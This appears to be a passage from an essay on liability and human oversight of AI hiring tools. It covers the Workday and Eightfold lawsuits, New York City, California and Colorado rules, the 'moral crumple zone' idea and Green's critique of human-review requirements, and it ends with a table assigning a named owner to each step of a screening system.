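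Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue one by one, but the plaintiffs say cost and complexity would make this unrealistic, according to Hoff (2026) in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. Many applicants also wouldn't know whom to sue. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* cites experts who think such cases have been rare partly because applicants don't know that an employer used AI.

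### When a vendor becomes an agent

Chang argues that a vendor's liability should depend on how much its output influences the decision. A vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any recruiter sees them, but not if it only supplies a database of candidates. Tools that make recommendations fall in between. Chang would treat their vendor as an agent if recruiters are free to reject the recommendations but almost never do.

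One objection is that an agent is supposed to be under the employer's control, and an employer can't control a model it can't inspect. Chang replies that the employer needs only the right to control the work, and it keeps that right as long as it can change the settings, audit the results, override a rejection or cancel the contract. Chang also doesn't expect liability to ruin the industry, because staffing agencies have operated under it for decades, and vendors and employers can agree in their contracts who will pay.

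However, the test would be hard to apply. A low override rate doesn't prove that recruiters defer to the score. Very fast rejections, which Chang treats as a sign that the vendor decides, could also come from a rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence. And if liability depends on what recruiters do with a recommendation, the same software could make Workday an agent of one employer but not of another. That supports Workday's argument against deciding all the claims together.

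In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment laws, had already taken down its guidance on AI in hiring. Applicants can still sue on their own behalf. Workday has argued that the age claim is undermined by a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Chang thinks the agent theory itself is safe because it rests on the word "agent" in the statute and on how courts have long understood it. Higher courts have not yet ruled on this argument.

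### The Eightfold suit and the right to see a score

In January 2026, two applicants sued another hiring-software company, Eightfold AI, in a California court. Their case, Kistler v. Eightfold AI, relies instead on the laws that govern credit bureaus and background checks. According to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, the complaint alleges that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from several sources and turns it into a match score, which applicants can neither see nor correct. If Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency", it must meet legal standards of accuracy and let people dispute mistakes.

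These plaintiffs don't have to show that the score harms a protected group. If an applicant's score is low because the software attached someone else's employment record to her name, she has a complaint whatever her age or race.

TechTarget's article argues against the suit. It says a credit bureau compiles and sells reports, whereas a company that sells database software doesn't become a bureau just because its customers store personal data there. That seems right for a plain database. It is less convincing if Eightfold itself collects outside information and calculates the score, and the two sides disagree about what Eightfold does. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the theory as one the case was testing.

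### State and city rules

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have some hiring tools audited for bias. The law covers software whose score or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, this happens only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence, including one reached by a person. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and their ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

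If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a work sample 25%, the law covers the tool. If the employer cuts the score's share to 30% and raises the work sample's to 35%, the tool may fall outside the law, although the score still determines the outcome in many close cases. If a recruiter combines the evidence in her head, there are no weights to compare, so the employer has to judge for itself whether the score counts most.

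Few employers seem to have decided that the law covers them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other employers may not have broken the law, since an outsider can't tell which of them use a covered tool. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible ones. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but employers have little reason to fear them if they don't expect anyone to check.

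California's rules, in force since October 2025, are much broader and cover software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They define an agent to include anyone who does an employer's traditional work on its behalf, even if software does some or all of it. This definition is close to Judge Lin's reasoning. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count for or against them in court.

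Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. The narrower replacement applies from January 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, education and credit. It focuses on telling people about the technology, explaining bad outcomes, and letting them correct data and ask for human review.

The table applies these tests to two groups at the invented employer, assuming that a vendor's model produces the score.

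| Rule | Part the software must play | 900 people rejected at the cutoff | 200 people whose files a recruiter reads beside the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Decides alone, or supplies a score on which others draw strongly | Covered | Only if the recruiter nearly always follows the score |
| UK, 2025 Act | Decides without meaningful human involvement | Covered | Not if the recruiter really considers each file |
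| New York City | Is the only or weightiest criterion, or overrules the others | Covered | Only if the score counts most |
| California | Makes the decision or helps a person make it | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Materially influences the decision | Covered | Probably covered |

An employer that wants to avoid the narrower rules has a reason to put a person next to the software, whether or not that person improves anything. California's approach gives it much less reason to do so. Under a rule that covers both groups, a court also doesn't need to work out how much a recruiter relied on the score, which researchers have found hard to measure even in experiments.

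### When the nearest person takes the blame

A person who works alongside the software can also be left with blame that belongs to someone else. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

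One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve had closed, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height suddenly had to take over.

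The operators and pilots did make mistakes, and a few famous accidents can't show how often people take undue blame. But the comparison fits some selection systems well. A recruiter may have thirty seconds per file and no way to see the weights. If she approves a discriminatory rejection, the record will show her name but may not mention the people who chose the system's target and her workload.

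People can also shift blame onto the algorithm. Kentucky judges released more people once a recommendation gave them some protection from blame, and a manager can tell a rejected applicant that "the system" turned her down. Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Asking for evidence before relying on oversight

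Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human reviewer can also make it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. For the paper, he surveyed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others stress the official's discretion or require meaningful human input. Washington State, for instance, lets public agencies use facial recognition for some important decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them.

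Green's first complaint is that most of the research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. A state might refuse to let a risk score jail people automatically because the score makes too many mistakes, yet accept the same score if the law gives a judge the final word, even though nobody has checked whether judges catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge.

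He would require an agency to first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the report was approved through a democratic process. He does not call for governments to ban algorithms or remove the reviewers, but adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates basic rights.

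The evidence has changed somewhat since 2022. In the randomised child-protection trials, workers with a score made better decisions than workers without one, so a flat claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too strong. But those trials are also a good example of the testing Green wants agencies to do. In the bail studies, most judges' overrides made things worse, and an agency that skips such testing risks the same result.

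The practical difficulty with his proposal is that an agency can't fully test how its staff will use a score before they use it. Approval in stages would solve most of this, with a silent trial first, then a limited randomised one, and general use only if the results are good. The approval should also state the conditions of the trial, such as how many cases each reviewer had per day, because the old evidence is no longer much use if the agency later doubles the caseload.

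Private employers don't answer to voters, so they would need a substitute for public approval. They could publish the report and have employee representatives or an outside auditor comment on it before the software is used. New York's experience suggests that someone other than the employer should decide whether the duty applies.

### The case for a named person

A good reply to Green is that a human decision-maker does more than catch errors. An applicant can ask a named person for reasons, and a higher court can reverse a judge. An organisation can discipline or retrain an official who keeps making the same mistake. A person can also consider facts that the database has no field for. Green cites the view that justice for individuals needs human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. On this view, society might reasonably keep a person in charge even if she is slightly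 less accurate than the software.

This is convincing for appeals but much less so for routine approval. Suppose 45 of the 900 people rejected at the cutoff ask for a review, and a manager spends twenty minutes on each. That takes 15 hours, whereas spending ten minutes on each of the 900 files would take 150. The people who appeal will give her information the software didn't have. They will also tend to be more confident than those who don't, so she should read a random sample of the other files too.

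The reply also works only if the named person can act on an appeal. A recruiter who can't see the weights or change the result can only listen to the applicant. In *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (2026), Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy describe two recent cases in which employers defeated discrimination claims without the courts deciding whether AI had been used. They add that such litigation can still raise questions about what the screening involved, which is another reason to know exactly how it worked.

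### An owner for each step

It is better to name one person for each step and to check that she has the power to do the job. One person named for the whole system would take the blame for even more decisions she could not control. Some of the necessary powers have to come from the vendor. Before signing, an employer should get the right to see what goes into the score and how much each input counts, to be told of every update, to keep the logs, and to give an auditor the data on rejected applicants. If the vendor refuses, the employer can leave the scoring feature off and use a simple formula of its own.

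The table shows one way to assign the steps. In a small organisation, one manager may be responsible for several of them, but the person who checks the results should not be the one who set the rules. A contract can settle who pays for a mistake, but the employer still needs someone who can explain the mistake and put it right.

| Step | Owner | Power the owner needs | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
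| 1. State the goal | Legislature for courts and public services; a named senior manager elsewhere | To refuse or withdraw the system | The purpose, the aims that the score leaves out, and who approved them |
| 2. Choose the target | Senior manager, with advice from a data scientist | To reject a convenient target and pay for a better one | The targets considered, and who would gain or lose a place under each |
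| 3. Gather the evidence | Head of recruitment, or the equivalent official | To drop an input, repeat a faulty test or have a file rated again | The source and date of each input, and whether a person or software rated it |
| 4. Set the weights | The senior manager who owns the target | To see the weights, approve every change and turn down a vendor that hides them | Each set of weights or instructions, the model version and the dates of use |
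| 5. Set the cutoff | Legislature or senior manager | To change the number of places and the staff time for reading | The cutoff, the reason for it, and the selection-rate ratios in each round |
| 6. Decide the case | Named reviewer | The full file, enough time, and authority to depart from the score without penalty | The reviewer's first answer, the score, the final decision, and the checkable fact behind any override |
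| 7. Hear exceptions and appeals | A manager or tribunal with no part in the first decision | To reverse the result and order a rescore of everyone with the same fault | The request, the evidence, the answer, and any rule that changed as a result |
| 8. Check results | An auditor who does not report to the owners of steps 2 to 5 | Access to outcomes and to data on rejected people, and authority to suspend the system | The findings, including those on people rejected, and what management did about them |
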